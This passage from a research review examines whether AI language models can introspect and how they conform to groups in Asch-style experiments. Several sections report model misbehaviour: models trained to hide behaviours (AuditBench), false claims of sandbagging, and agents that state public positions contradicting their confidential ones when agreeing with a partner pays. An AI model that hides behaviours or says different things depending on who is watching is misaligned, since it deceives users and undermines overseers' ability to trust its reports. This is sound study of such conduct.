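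Models also don't reliably describe what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to have known quirks, then asked them general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, fewer than 10% of the answers described the quirk. Betley and colleagues got better results, perhaps partly because they asked specifically about risk.

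Shenoy and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, on pairs of models and correct descriptions. The adapter raised accuracy on quirks absent from its training to 38% in the smallest model and 77% in the largest. A Llama version also elicited at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, a set of models trained to hide a behaviour. So models can contain information about their behaviour that their ordinary answers leave out. But the adapter also produced claims of deliberate underperformance in about 16% of answers from models that had no such behaviour.

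### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

Fine-tuning leaves it unclear whether a report depends on the model's state at the time. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by changing the state directly. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations while it answered a question. The prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts into the model and asked whether it detected one.

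At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from seeing that word in its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

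In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. The transcript was the same in both cases, so an observer with only the transcript could not have predicted the difference. Nisbett and Wilson looked for this kind of advantage over observers in human reports and mostly failed to find it.

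Even so, Opus 4.1 failed on most trials. With "ocean" injected, it once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also warns that the model may have made up its description of an injected thought as "overly intense".

Later work supports the basic result in other models but suggests it is narrower. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Nearly three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is, much as people in Nisbett and Wilson's account guess at the causes of their behaviour.

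They also found that injections could make Qwen agree to strange claims. At one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, although it detected injections more often than that. In a smaller model, a tendency to say yes may fully explain the reports of injected thoughts. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say yes when asked about injected thoughts, but had an equal effect on its answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

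Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detecting an injection and naming it depend largely on different layers in Gemma3-27B. Before post-training, the model claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection as with one. After post-training, it made no false claims but missed most injections. When the researchers removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false claims rose from 0% to 7%. A denial can therefore be a trained response that hides information the model has.

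Researchers still disagree about whether any of this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires a model to represent its own state as a state, not merely to be affected by it. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a threshold. The program's reports would be accurate, but it would not be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

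In another condition, only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and nothing was injected into its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. This suggests that they detect unusual states in general, though Claude Opus 4.1 was not among the models tested.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that some of these tasks may also be easier than they look. OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences and had to identify the one whose internal representation the researchers had altered. The finished base model was right 90% of the time, against 11% by chance. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations could find the altered sentence 37% of the time before the model had any training. The change is easy to detect, so a correct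 answer does not imply access to anything less obvious, such as the reasons for a choice.

### What does a rating from 0 to 9 measure?

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' numerical self-ratings, like those used in attitude scales, with the models' activations. They used probes, which read activations along a direction without changing them. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each held 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was.

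The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Over the ten turns, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose. Even where a rating and its probe were significantly and positively related, probe readings taken before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 14% for readings taken after it.

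The rating question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its level at the next ordinary turn, and a question about the length of the model's last reply moved it just as far. This fits the different-states account better than Kocielnik and colleagues' results do. Any request for a bare number seems to put the model in a different state, so if the rating describes any state, it describes that one.

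Steering along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings draw on something internal. But they were not specific to the state being rated. A rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. A model's rating of itself was almost as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant". In larger models, ratings were no more closely related to the earlier state and no more likely to match the right probe.

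The probes may measure the emotion expressed in the text more than any state of the model. Also, the reading taken after the question comes from the same step that produces the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. That would make the link between this reading and the rating look too strong, but the link before the question would still be weak.

### Can accuracy show where a report comes from?

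Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, argues that accurate reports alone cannot show that a model has read its internal state, because a model that relies entirely on the prompt could give the same answers. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to change the relevant state while keeping the prompt fixed, or change the prompt while keeping that state fixed.

Konrad tested three open-weight models in the second way. Each model first answered questions while steered towards joy, anger, fear or calm. It then predicted, without steering, how it would answer under one of these emotions. Some prompts included example answers from a different emotion.

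Without examples, the predictions were slightly closer in wording to the model's answers under the named emotion than to its answers under the other one. With examples from the other emotion, they were closer to the answers under that emotion in all three models. The shift was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, at about 14% of the maximum possible. When the model first had to identify correctly which emotion the examples came from, the shift towards them fell to around zero.

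The experiment is less convincing than the argument behind it. The model was not under the influence of joy or anger when it made its prediction, so it had no such state to read, and the examples were a reasonable basis for the prediction. But the argument applies directly to questionnaires that follow a task. If an agent's rating changes when a researcher edits the transcript but not the agent's behaviour, the rating depends at least partly on the transcript.

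### Why an accurate report does not validate an attitude scale

Even if the agent that switched from Rome to New York ran on a model that detects every injected concept, its answer to "I was influenced by the group" could still be uninformative. These models may detect an injection only because it is abnormal. The model processes the five peer answers as ordinary text, so there may be nothing unusual to detect even if they caused the switch.

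A rating scale also has to meet two requirements that detecting an injection does not. A 6 should mean more influence than a 2, and the number should not rise because the agent has become more cheerful or more inclined to agree. Even a rating that accurately tracked some internal state might track one with no effect on the choice. This seems to have happened when trait descriptions changed the models' self-reports but not their play.

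The abilities found so far also seem separate enough that a model's success at one is not good evidence that it has another. Detecting an injection and naming it rely on different mechanisms, and Lindsey found that recognising an unintended word depended on a different layer from noticing an injected thought.

Plunkett and colleagues' design offers a better way to validate the influence rating. A researcher could train versions of the agent to give different amounts of weight to other participants' answers, without describing that weight in words, and then estimate it from each version's choices. Ratings collected in new sessions should rise with that weight and stay the same when training changes something unrelated, such as answer length.

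## When an agent goes along with a group, does its stated view change too?

In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch put one real participant in a room with seven to nine actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was obvious, but on certain trials the actors, who spoke first, all named the same wrong line. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani recount in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) that participants gave the group's wrong answer on about 32% of those trials. When a single actor gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

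In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why people follow a group. In informational conformity, people treat the group's answers as evidence about what is correct. In normative conformity, they want acceptance or want to avoid conflict. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* that normative conformity should be stronger when others can see the answer, while informational conformity can change what the person privately believes. So someone whom the group has persuaded should also give the new answer in private, while someone who is only avoiding conflict should go back to the old one.

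A researcher could apply the same test to the agent that switched from Rome to New York by asking the question again and promising that the other participants will not see the answer. With people, the promise removes a real risk of disapproval. The agent's five peers are invented and could never have disapproved of it, so the promise only adds another sentence to the prompt.

### From lines to multiple-choice questions

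*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced Asch's line-judgment task with ordinary questions. Small open-weight models such as Llama-3-8B read a dialogue in which every earlier participant gave the same wrong answer, then answered last. They switched to the group's answer more often as the number of participants grew. When the earlier participants gave differing wrong answers instead, Llama-3-8B's accuracy barely fell, so the dialogue format did not cause the switching. Models were also more likely to switch when they were initially less confident.

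Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built an early benchmark for this behaviour, called BenchForm. It has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. The model answers each one alone, and then answers it after six other participants have spoken. Three of the arrangements are meant to mislead it:

- Wrong Guidance: all six give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the six are right in several earlier rounds and wrong in the last one.
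- Doubt: the six are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last one.

The score is a conformity rate:

conformity rate = questions answered correctly alone but wrongly with the group / questions answered correctly alone

GPT-4o's rate was 24% under Wrong Guidance, 38% under Trust and 27% under Doubt. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rates were 10%, 15% and 43%.

The Doubt figures do not measure conformity in the usual sense, because a model that gets the question wrong has gone against six participants who just gave the right answer. It may well have learned to distrust them, which is nearly the opposite of what Asch studied. The formula also counts any wrong answer, including one that nobody in the group gave. Weng and colleagues accept that BenchForm is a necessary but not sufficient test for conformity.

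### When a changed answer is not conformity

A model may also change its answer simply because someone asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Hao and colleagues kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave them 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

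- Self-reflection: the agent reconsiders without any information about the others.
- Stance only: the agent sees the other four answers.
- Full reasoning: the agent sees the other answers and the reasons for them.

A case counts as strict conformity if the agent keeps its first answer under self-reflection but, in the stance-only condition, changes it to an answer that one of its peers gave.

Self-reflection alone changed 37% of the answers. The stance-only condition changed 47%, or 2,436 answers, but in 1,342 of these cases (55.1%) the agent had also changed its answer under self-reflection. Without the self-reflection control, researchers might have counted all 2,436 changes as conformity.

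| | Changed after seeing peers' answers | Kept after seeing peers' answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed under self-reflection | 1,342 | 581 | 1,923 |
| Kept under self-reflection | 1,094 | 2,183 | 3,277 |

Of the 1,094 agents that changed only after seeing their peers' answers, 960 moved to an answer a peer had given. The strict conformity rate is therefore 960 out of 3,277, or 29.3%.

Peers may still have had some influence in the cases that make up the 55.1%. An agent that was going to change its answer anyway might have picked the new one because a peer gave it, and the two new answers were not always the same.

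The 29.3% figure may also be somewhat too high. In 581 cases the agent changed its answer under self-reflection but kept it after seeing the others. Some of these agents may have found that a peer agreed with them, but others probably changed by chance. Chance must also have produced some of the 1,094 opposite cases, where the agent kept its answer under self-reflection but changed it after seeing the others, because an agent that kept its answer in one self-reflection run might have changed it in a second. On another set of questions, even identical first prompts gave different answers in 22% of comparisons, although Hao and colleagues had set the randomness to zero. Still, the two counts would be about equal if peers had no influence, so the gap between them is good evidence that peers matter.

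The baseline rate of changed answers depends on the wording of the request and the model. On that second set of questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 9% of answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 17%. On MMLU-Pro, self-reflection changed 12% of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Without this control, researchers could mistake Qwen3-Plus's high rate of change for strong conformity even if the group had no effect.

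This also makes Zhu and colleagues' result on confidence harder to interpret. An unsure model may follow the group, as unsure people do, but its answers are probably also the most likely to change by chance.

### Evidence or approval?

Strict conformity does not show why an agent changed its answer. Hao and colleagues liken their stance-only condition to normative influence and their full-reasoning condition to informational influence. The comparison is loose, because an answer given without reasoning is also evidence. If four other agents all choose C, an unsure agent has a good reason to move towards C whether or not it wants their approval.

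Much of the behaviour does look like the use of evidence, because agents favoured correct answers in a way that a tendency to agree with peers would not explain by itself. Of the 960 strict cases, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Hao and colleagues also adjusted for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. After that adjustment, agents that started wrong and had at least one correct peer moved to the right answer about 33% of the time, while agents that started right moved to a wrong one about 24% of the time.

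Agents also respond to arguments, though not always to good ones. Hao and colleagues separately tested how models respond to a single peer's wrong answer with varying support, using 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to give way. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it came with no support, 78% when it came with generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when it came with a plausible but wrong argument about the question. The specific argument also worked best on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. Compared with a plain assertion that the answer was correct, the generic text made neither of these models more likely to adopt the answer, and it made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to. So GPT-4o seems to give some weight to the mere appearance of reasoning, which is a poor use of evidence but has little to do with approval.

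In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two motives by estimating how much weight models give to their own information and to advisors' decisions. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made medical, legal and investment decisions. Each time, the model had one clue of its own and the decisions of one to three advisors, and the prompt stated how accurate each source was. A weight of 1 means the model relied on a source exactly as much as its stated accuracy justified.

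| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own clue | Weight on advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Zhong and colleagues describe the extra weight on advisors in the legal task as normative-like, and suggest that high uncertainty pushes models from weighing evidence towards following the group. The extra weight is weak evidence of a wish for approval, though, because nothing in the task rewarded agreement, and a weight of 1.55 only means treating an advisor who is right 55% of the time as if they were right about 58% of the time. Each level of accuracy also came with its own story, so the switch between law and medicine could explain the difference, rather than the level of uncertainty.

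Bito and colleagues took a more direct approach, changing the social stakes while keeping the evidence the same. In their prompts, 20 people vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room, a question with no right answer. The prompt assigns the agent a private preference and reports that a few of its colleagues prefer the other fruit. The ballot is either secret or public, with each person's vote visible to everyone. The prompts differ only in the sentence describing the ballot, so a higher rate of conformity in the public vote cannot come from better information about the fruit.

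Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to any of the changes. Five of the six models also conformed more when their colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, which gave the models an informational reason to follow them.

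This is better evidence of normative conformity than overweighted advice, at least as a description of behaviour. But it is narrow, because the example prompts all concern the same two fruits, and most of the models ran with little or no randomness, so the 120 repetitions of each condition add little. The agent's original preference was also only a line in the prompt, so the agent had no view of its own to abandon.

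Bito and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of conformity inside Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded its activations just before the vote and subtracted those for the secret ballot from those for the named one. They also took the difference between prompts in which the agent's colleagues had and had not seen the room. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two differences pointed in different directions, which they take as a sign of distinct mechanisms, though their analysis is still under way. But each difference includes every effect of the added sentence, so the directions may differ only because one sentence is about ballots and the other is about walls and lighting. Sentences on the same topics that leave the vote unchanged would be a useful comparison.

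### Does it matter who is in the group?

Soffer and colleagues asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, after seven peers had all given the same wrong answer. They varied only who the peers were. In one version, the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue and labelled the peers as Blue or Green, without explaining what the groups meant.

Models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when peers had no labels, 16.4% when peers were from their own colour group, and 4.2% when peers were from the other group. A colour carries no information about accuracy, so an agent that used its peers purely as evidence would ignore it. But the agents also had nothing to gain from pleasing the Blue group. They may have learned from human writing to trust their own group, which doesn't fit neatly into either of Deutsch and Gerard's categories.

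Conformity rose to 17.4% when peers were labelled as AI, but was 11.8% when they were labelled as human, which was not significantly different from the unlabelled condition. Zhong and colleagues found that models gave human and AI advisors almost identical weight, so this preference for AI peers may depend on the task.

For researchers who want to use models in place of people, the results are mixed. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, people's conformity was 58% with their own group and 8% with another group, compared with 32% in Asch's original arrangement. The models also conformed more with their own group and less with another, but their own group had a much smaller effect on them than it did on people. A simulation of Asch's experiment with these models would have missed one of its best-known findings, that an ally reduces conformity. When one peer from the same group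 as the majority gave the right answer, conformity hardly changed. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally came from the other one, conformity rose to 21.4%.

Asking the models to reason step by step halved conformity in the condition without labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. Small differences remained for the colour groups. Results from agents that answer immediately may therefore not apply to agents that reason first.

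### Public and off-the-record answers

None of these experiments asks the same agent for a public and a private answer at the same moment. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, did this with ten models. Two agents running on the same model discuss a decision for five rounds. They decide whether to promote a candidate, endorse a climate bill or submit a scientific manuscript, and their roles give them reasons to disagree. On each turn, an agent produces four outputs in a fixed order:

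1. an off-the-record survey of 15 ratings
2. an off-the-record statement, which starts with its decision
3. a public survey with the same 15 items
4. a public statement, which also starts with its decision

The prompt describes the off-the-record answers as confidential. Only the public statement enters the conversation, so neither agent sees the other three outputs again.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues then changed what the first agent had at stake. In some runs, past events or future plans gave the agent something to lose by disagreeing with its partner, for example because the partner had sponsored the agent's career. In others, the added background gave the agent more reason to stick to its role. A third set of runs had no added background. No prompt told the agents to agree or to persuade anyone.

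The first agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed 2.8% of the time with no added background, 0.5% when the background supported its role, and 39.9% when agreement was advantageous. In that last condition, the partner had no such advantage, and its decisions differed less than 1% of the time. The rate varied widely between models and was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

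The 9% could reflect independence, but a low rate can also mean that both answers moved together. The next table shows how often the first agent agreed with its partner's public position when it expected to depend on the partner in the future.

| Model | Agreed in public | Agreed off the record | Own two answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
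| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 27% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11% | 27% | 21% |

With no added background, none of these models agreed in public more than 12% of the time. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its public answer but mostly kept its private one, as normative conformity predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in public 1% of the time without the added background and 36% with it. Most of that change also appeared in its private answers, so a researcher who looked only at the gap between public and private answers would have missed it.

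The change in Claude Opus 4.6's private answer is also hard to attribute to informational influence, because the background was about the relationship and added no evidence about the decision. The same background was in the prompt when the agent answered off the record, so the pressure was present then too.

DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, agreed with its partner more often in private than in public. The percentages imply that in about 14 of its 16 mismatches in this condition, it agreed only in private, which public accommodation cannot explain.

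### Is the off-the-record answer the real one?

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues claim only that the agents' answers change with the audience. They do not treat the off-the-record answer as the agent's true belief, and the evidence supports their caution.

The conditions with almost no divergence show that the word "confidential" does not reverse an agent's decision by itself. The private answer could still be a performance. Human writing contains many characters who agree in a meeting and complain about it afterwards, and a model that has learned this pattern could write a private objection whenever a character's judgement conflicts with its interests. Without that conflict, the character has nothing to object to, so we would expect little divergence whether the private answer is a performance or the agent's actual view.

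The partner's off-the-record statements partly support the performance explanation. The experiment's design put no pressure on the partner, and its decisions rarely differed. Yet in one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the partner conceded off the record that its own proposal was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly". The promise of confidentiality may prompt such admissions whether or not the agent has held anything back.

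The survey ratings also moved much less than the decisions. When agreement was advantageous, the first agent's private ratings averaged 2.0% of the scale lower than its public ones on items about agreement and confidence, 0.9% lower on items about the merits of the decision, and 3.2% higher on items about social and professional risk. These averages include models that hardly reacted, but even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose decisions differed over 90% of the time, the gap on the merits was only 5.3%. If the agent had one view for its partner and another for itself, its ratings of the case should have differed more. A researcher who used the survey as a manipulation check could easily have concluded that the social pressure had little effect.

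A private answer would be more informative if something depended on it. In Bito and colleagues' secret ballot, the vote still counts towards the group's decision, so the agent is making a choice, not just describing one. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues could add a secret vote that decides the promotion. If Gemini 3.1 Pro voted in line with its off-the-record statement, that statement would at least predict what it does when its partner cannot see. If it voted as it had in public, the private statement would look more like role-play.

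Researchers simulating people might not mind if it were, because they want a realistic character. But they would need to know that people in the same situation also divide their answers this way, and the study had no human participants.

### Asking agents why they conformed

Agents sometimes explained off the record why their public and private views differed. One Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agent wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". This explanation does not pass Nisbett and Wilson's observer test, because an observer could have inferred it from the prompt, which described the sponsorship, and the conversation, which included the agent's public change of mind.

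Weng and colleagues took 514 cases that BenchForm counts as conformity and asked the model why it had chosen its answer, what it thought of the others' answers and what it would choose if asked again. Llama3-70B reported that the group had influenced it in 160 of 254 cases (63%), and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260 (3%).

The models' behaviour differed much less. Qwen2-72B had the higher conformity rate under Wrong Guidance (29% against 15%) and the lower one under Trust (31% against 44%). The difference in admissions probably reflects how each model describes itself more than how far the group influenced it. Some of the denials may also have been correct. The cases include the Doubt protocol, in which the model had gone against the group, and Hao and colleagues' results suggest that other answers would have changed without any peers.

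The last of the three questions resembles a test of private acceptance. Llama3-70B said it would change its answer in 59% of cases and Qwen2-72B in 12%. The group may have persuaded Qwen2-72B more thoroughly, but asking a model to justify its answer may itself hint that the answer is wrong, and models differ in how readily they change their answers when asked again.

Zhong and colleagues object to treating a model's explanations of its choices as evidence of its motives. Yan Leng and Yuan Yuan had earlier concluded that GPT-4's conformity was informational, partly because GPT-4 explained its choices in terms of Bayesian reasoning. Zhong and colleagues think such explanations probably echo scientific writing in the training data and do not reveal the model's motives. The same objection applies to explanations about career risk, since there is also plenty of writing about office politics.

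They did not test this objection, and an explanation can use familiar phrases and still be right. If it is right, it should change when the real influence changes. Soffer and colleagues' colour groups would allow a simple test, because a researcher can work out from the choices how much the label affected each model. The researcher could then ask every agent how much its peers' group had mattered. If the models that favour their own colour most also report the largest influence, and their reports are more accurate than the estimates of an observer who has only the transcript, their explanations are more than plausible stories.

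## Is the agent conforming, or acting out an experiment it recognises?

An agent that switches from Rome to New York after reading five wrong answers may have recognised Asch's conformity experiment. Textbooks and websites describe the experiment and its result, and models learn from such text. The agent may therefore follow the group because it has learned that participants often do.

The same worry applies to experiments on people. In 1962, the psychiatrist Martin Orne used the term demand characteristics for the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what the researcher expects to find. Participants who pick up on these cues may change their behaviour to match the expectation, sometimes without noticing. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of experiments with groups of agents, cites an early example from Orne's hypnosis research, where the effect appeared only in subjects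 who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

A person who has never heard of Asch can only guess the hypothesis from cues in the room, but a model's training data may include the procedure, the hypothesis and the share of people who conformed. This is a form of contamination, in which a test and its answers appear in the training data. If agents match Asch's figures because they were trained on them, the match is no evidence that they would predict people's behaviour in a new experiment. The match could also mislead researchers who want to understand the model itself, since conformity that depends on recognising a famous experiment may not occur when agents work together on ordinary tasks.

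Recognising the experiment could even make an agent's self-reports look valid. An agent playing an Asch participant might switch its answer and then give a high rating to "I was influenced by the group", because both fit the role. The rating would match the behaviour, but the match would be little evidence of how the agent responds to groups in general.

### Naming the experiment

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate conformity from recognition with a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. It reruns classic experiments while varying three features of the prompt:

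- **Name:** the prompt either says which experiment this is or presents the task as routine.
- **Content:** the task is either the textbook version or one with the same structure and invented content.
- **Persona:** the agent has no persona, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one.

In the conformity experiment, scripted participants give the same wrong answer before the agent replies. The textbook task is to match lines by length, and the invented one is to match strings of symbols. The table shows how often agents without a persona gave the group's wrong answer, with 120 trials in each cell.

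| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

Naming the experiment did not change how the two Llama models behaved, but it greatly changed the behaviour of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When that model conformed, it stated the correct answer about the lines and then gave the group's answer instead, in one case writing that it was following the group's consensus. But a person who gives in to avoid embarrassment also knows the right answer, so these explanations do not show whether the model was conforming or acting out an experiment it recognised.

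The 83% rate is more than twice the human rate of about a third, so the model was not just reproducing the published percentage. It may have been playing a participant who conforms. Repeating that performance 120 times produces a group far more conformist than Asch's, which makes such agents poor stand-ins for people even when they know the experiment well.

Llama 3.3 70B did conform in named trials when it had the agreeable persona, at a rate of 46% with lines but only 4% with symbols. Bose interprets this drop as a sign that the model was recalling the specific experiment. The agent's persona includes valuing group harmony, which is close to an instruction to conform, but it was the same in both versions and can't explain the difference by itself. The Llama models also made more errors with symbols than with lines when they answered alone, but their error rate of up to 10% seems too low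 to account for a drop of 42 percentage points. With the same persona, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% of trials with lines and 86% with symbols, so its behaviour depended much less on the familiar task.

The zeros in the unnamed trials do not show that models conform only when someone names the experiment. Comparing lines of clearly different lengths is easy, and Zhu and colleagues found that models follow a group more when unsure of the answer. The agents may also have recognised the experiment without its name, since few other situations involve several people giving the same wrong answer about the length of a line. A model that recognised it could have resisted the group to show its independence. Bose has not yet tested whether models can recognise the experiment from the structure of the task alone.

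### Did the name work as an instruction?

The named prompt tells the agent it is in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. Even without information about Asch, a model could treat the word "conformity" as a request to conform. Bose accepts this as a serious alternative explanation to recognition and claims only that the effect depends on the label.

gpt-oss-120B conformed half as often with symbols as with lines, even though the label was the same. This suggests but does not establish that the label isn't the whole explanation, because Bose used only one scenario for each kind of content and the two may differ in other ways.

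The benchmark's framing experiment gives better evidence that the model used prior knowledge. Participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with the same outcomes described as either gains or losses. People tend to choose the certain option for gains and the gamble for losses. Without the name, gpt-oss-120B almost always took the certain option. With the name, it did so 99% of the time for gains and 38% for losses. The word "framing" does not indicate which option to choose, so the model probably drew on some knowledge of the human pattern.

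The effect was even larger with an invented scenario (79 percentage points) than with the textbook one (62). If the model were recalling a published figure, the textbook scenario should have produced the larger effect. The model may instead have learned the general form of a framing experiment and applied it to new material. If so, changing the surface content is not enough to remove contamination.

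But naming a famous experiment doesn't always produce its well-known result. In the sunk-cost experiment, which tests whether people stick with a failing project because they have already spent money on it, gpt-oss-120B showed essentially no effect with or without the name. The prompts described abandoning the project as more cost-effective, which may have made the right choice too obvious.

Bose proposes a test with false labels, which nobody has yet run on this benchmark. The prompt might label a line-matching task as an anchoring study (a test of whether an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it), or an estimation task as the Asch experiment. If the agent's behaviour follows the false label, the agent is responding to the label rather than to what it recognises in the task.

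Even a false label would still pair Asch's name with the word "conformity". A researcher could test their effects separately by calling the task "Asch's line experiment" in one version and "a conformity study" by an invented psychologist in another. An agent that conforms only in the first version must be using some knowledge of Asch. If it conforms only in the second, it is probably treating the word "conformity" as an instruction.

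### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* assesses 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026 against six requirements: varied agent profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. At least 91.1% of the studies failed one or more requirements, and only 14 studies met all six.

Unawareness means that agents do not know the hypothesis or the design. To check this, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to identify the experiment. A study failed if at least three models identified the experiment. Only 37.7% of the studies with enough information passed, and the pass rate for studies of conformity and peer influence was 15.6%.

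Minimal control means the prompt should not tell agents to behave in the way the study hopes to observe. One fake-news simulation, for example, told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Of all the studies, 46.7% met this requirement, as did 59.4% of those on conformity. Models made these judgements too, and agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The true pass rates for both requirements may be lower, because researchers who leave their prompts out of a paper are probably more likely to have violated the requirements.

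Newer models seem to recognise more experiments. The six newer models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4. The researchers conclude that more capable models are less suitable for replicating these experiments. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase could come from the choice of studies. Running the old and new models on the same prompts would show whether the newer models do recognise more.

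The failure rate also overstates how many published results depend on agents recognising the experiment. The audit used models from 2026, which may recognise a design that the agents in the original study did not. And an agent can recognise an experiment without acting on that knowledge.

The researchers reran five simulations under their own rules to see whether the failures mattered. In the fake-news simulation, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33% when the researchers removed the instruction to show confirmation bias. They changed nothing else, so the drop can be attributed to the instruction.

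The reruns on unawareness are less clear. One simulation tested whether agents befriend their enemies' enemies, as the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory predicts. When the prompt stated who liked whom, agents often cited Heider in their reasoning, and 61% of groups ended up balanced, as the theory predicts. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, 34% of groups did. Hiding the relationships made the theory harder to recognise but also gave agents less information to act on, and either change could explain the drop.

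In a rerun of a conformity study, GPT-4o mini adopted its peers' answers less often when it learned their views through discussion than when the prompt listed them. This difference might not come from the model recognising the experiment, because a discussion also contains arguments and hesitation.

The interaction requirement also fits conformity research badly. Most studies that script the peers' answers would fail it, even though Asch scripted his actors' answers too, which is why Bose did the same. The researchers intend their rules for claims about human society and exempt studies that are only about how a group of machines behaves. Unawareness still matters in those studies if they are meant to predict what agents do outside an experiment.

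### Changing what pays

Researchers can also detect a remembered result by changing the rules so that the remembered behaviour no longer makes sense. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with economic games and 12 open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so accepting any offer earns more points than rejecting it. But people tend to reject offers below about a third of the points. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player received 40 points for rejecting. A player who wants the most points should now reject anything below 40, while a player who repeats the human pattern would still accept 33 or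 37.

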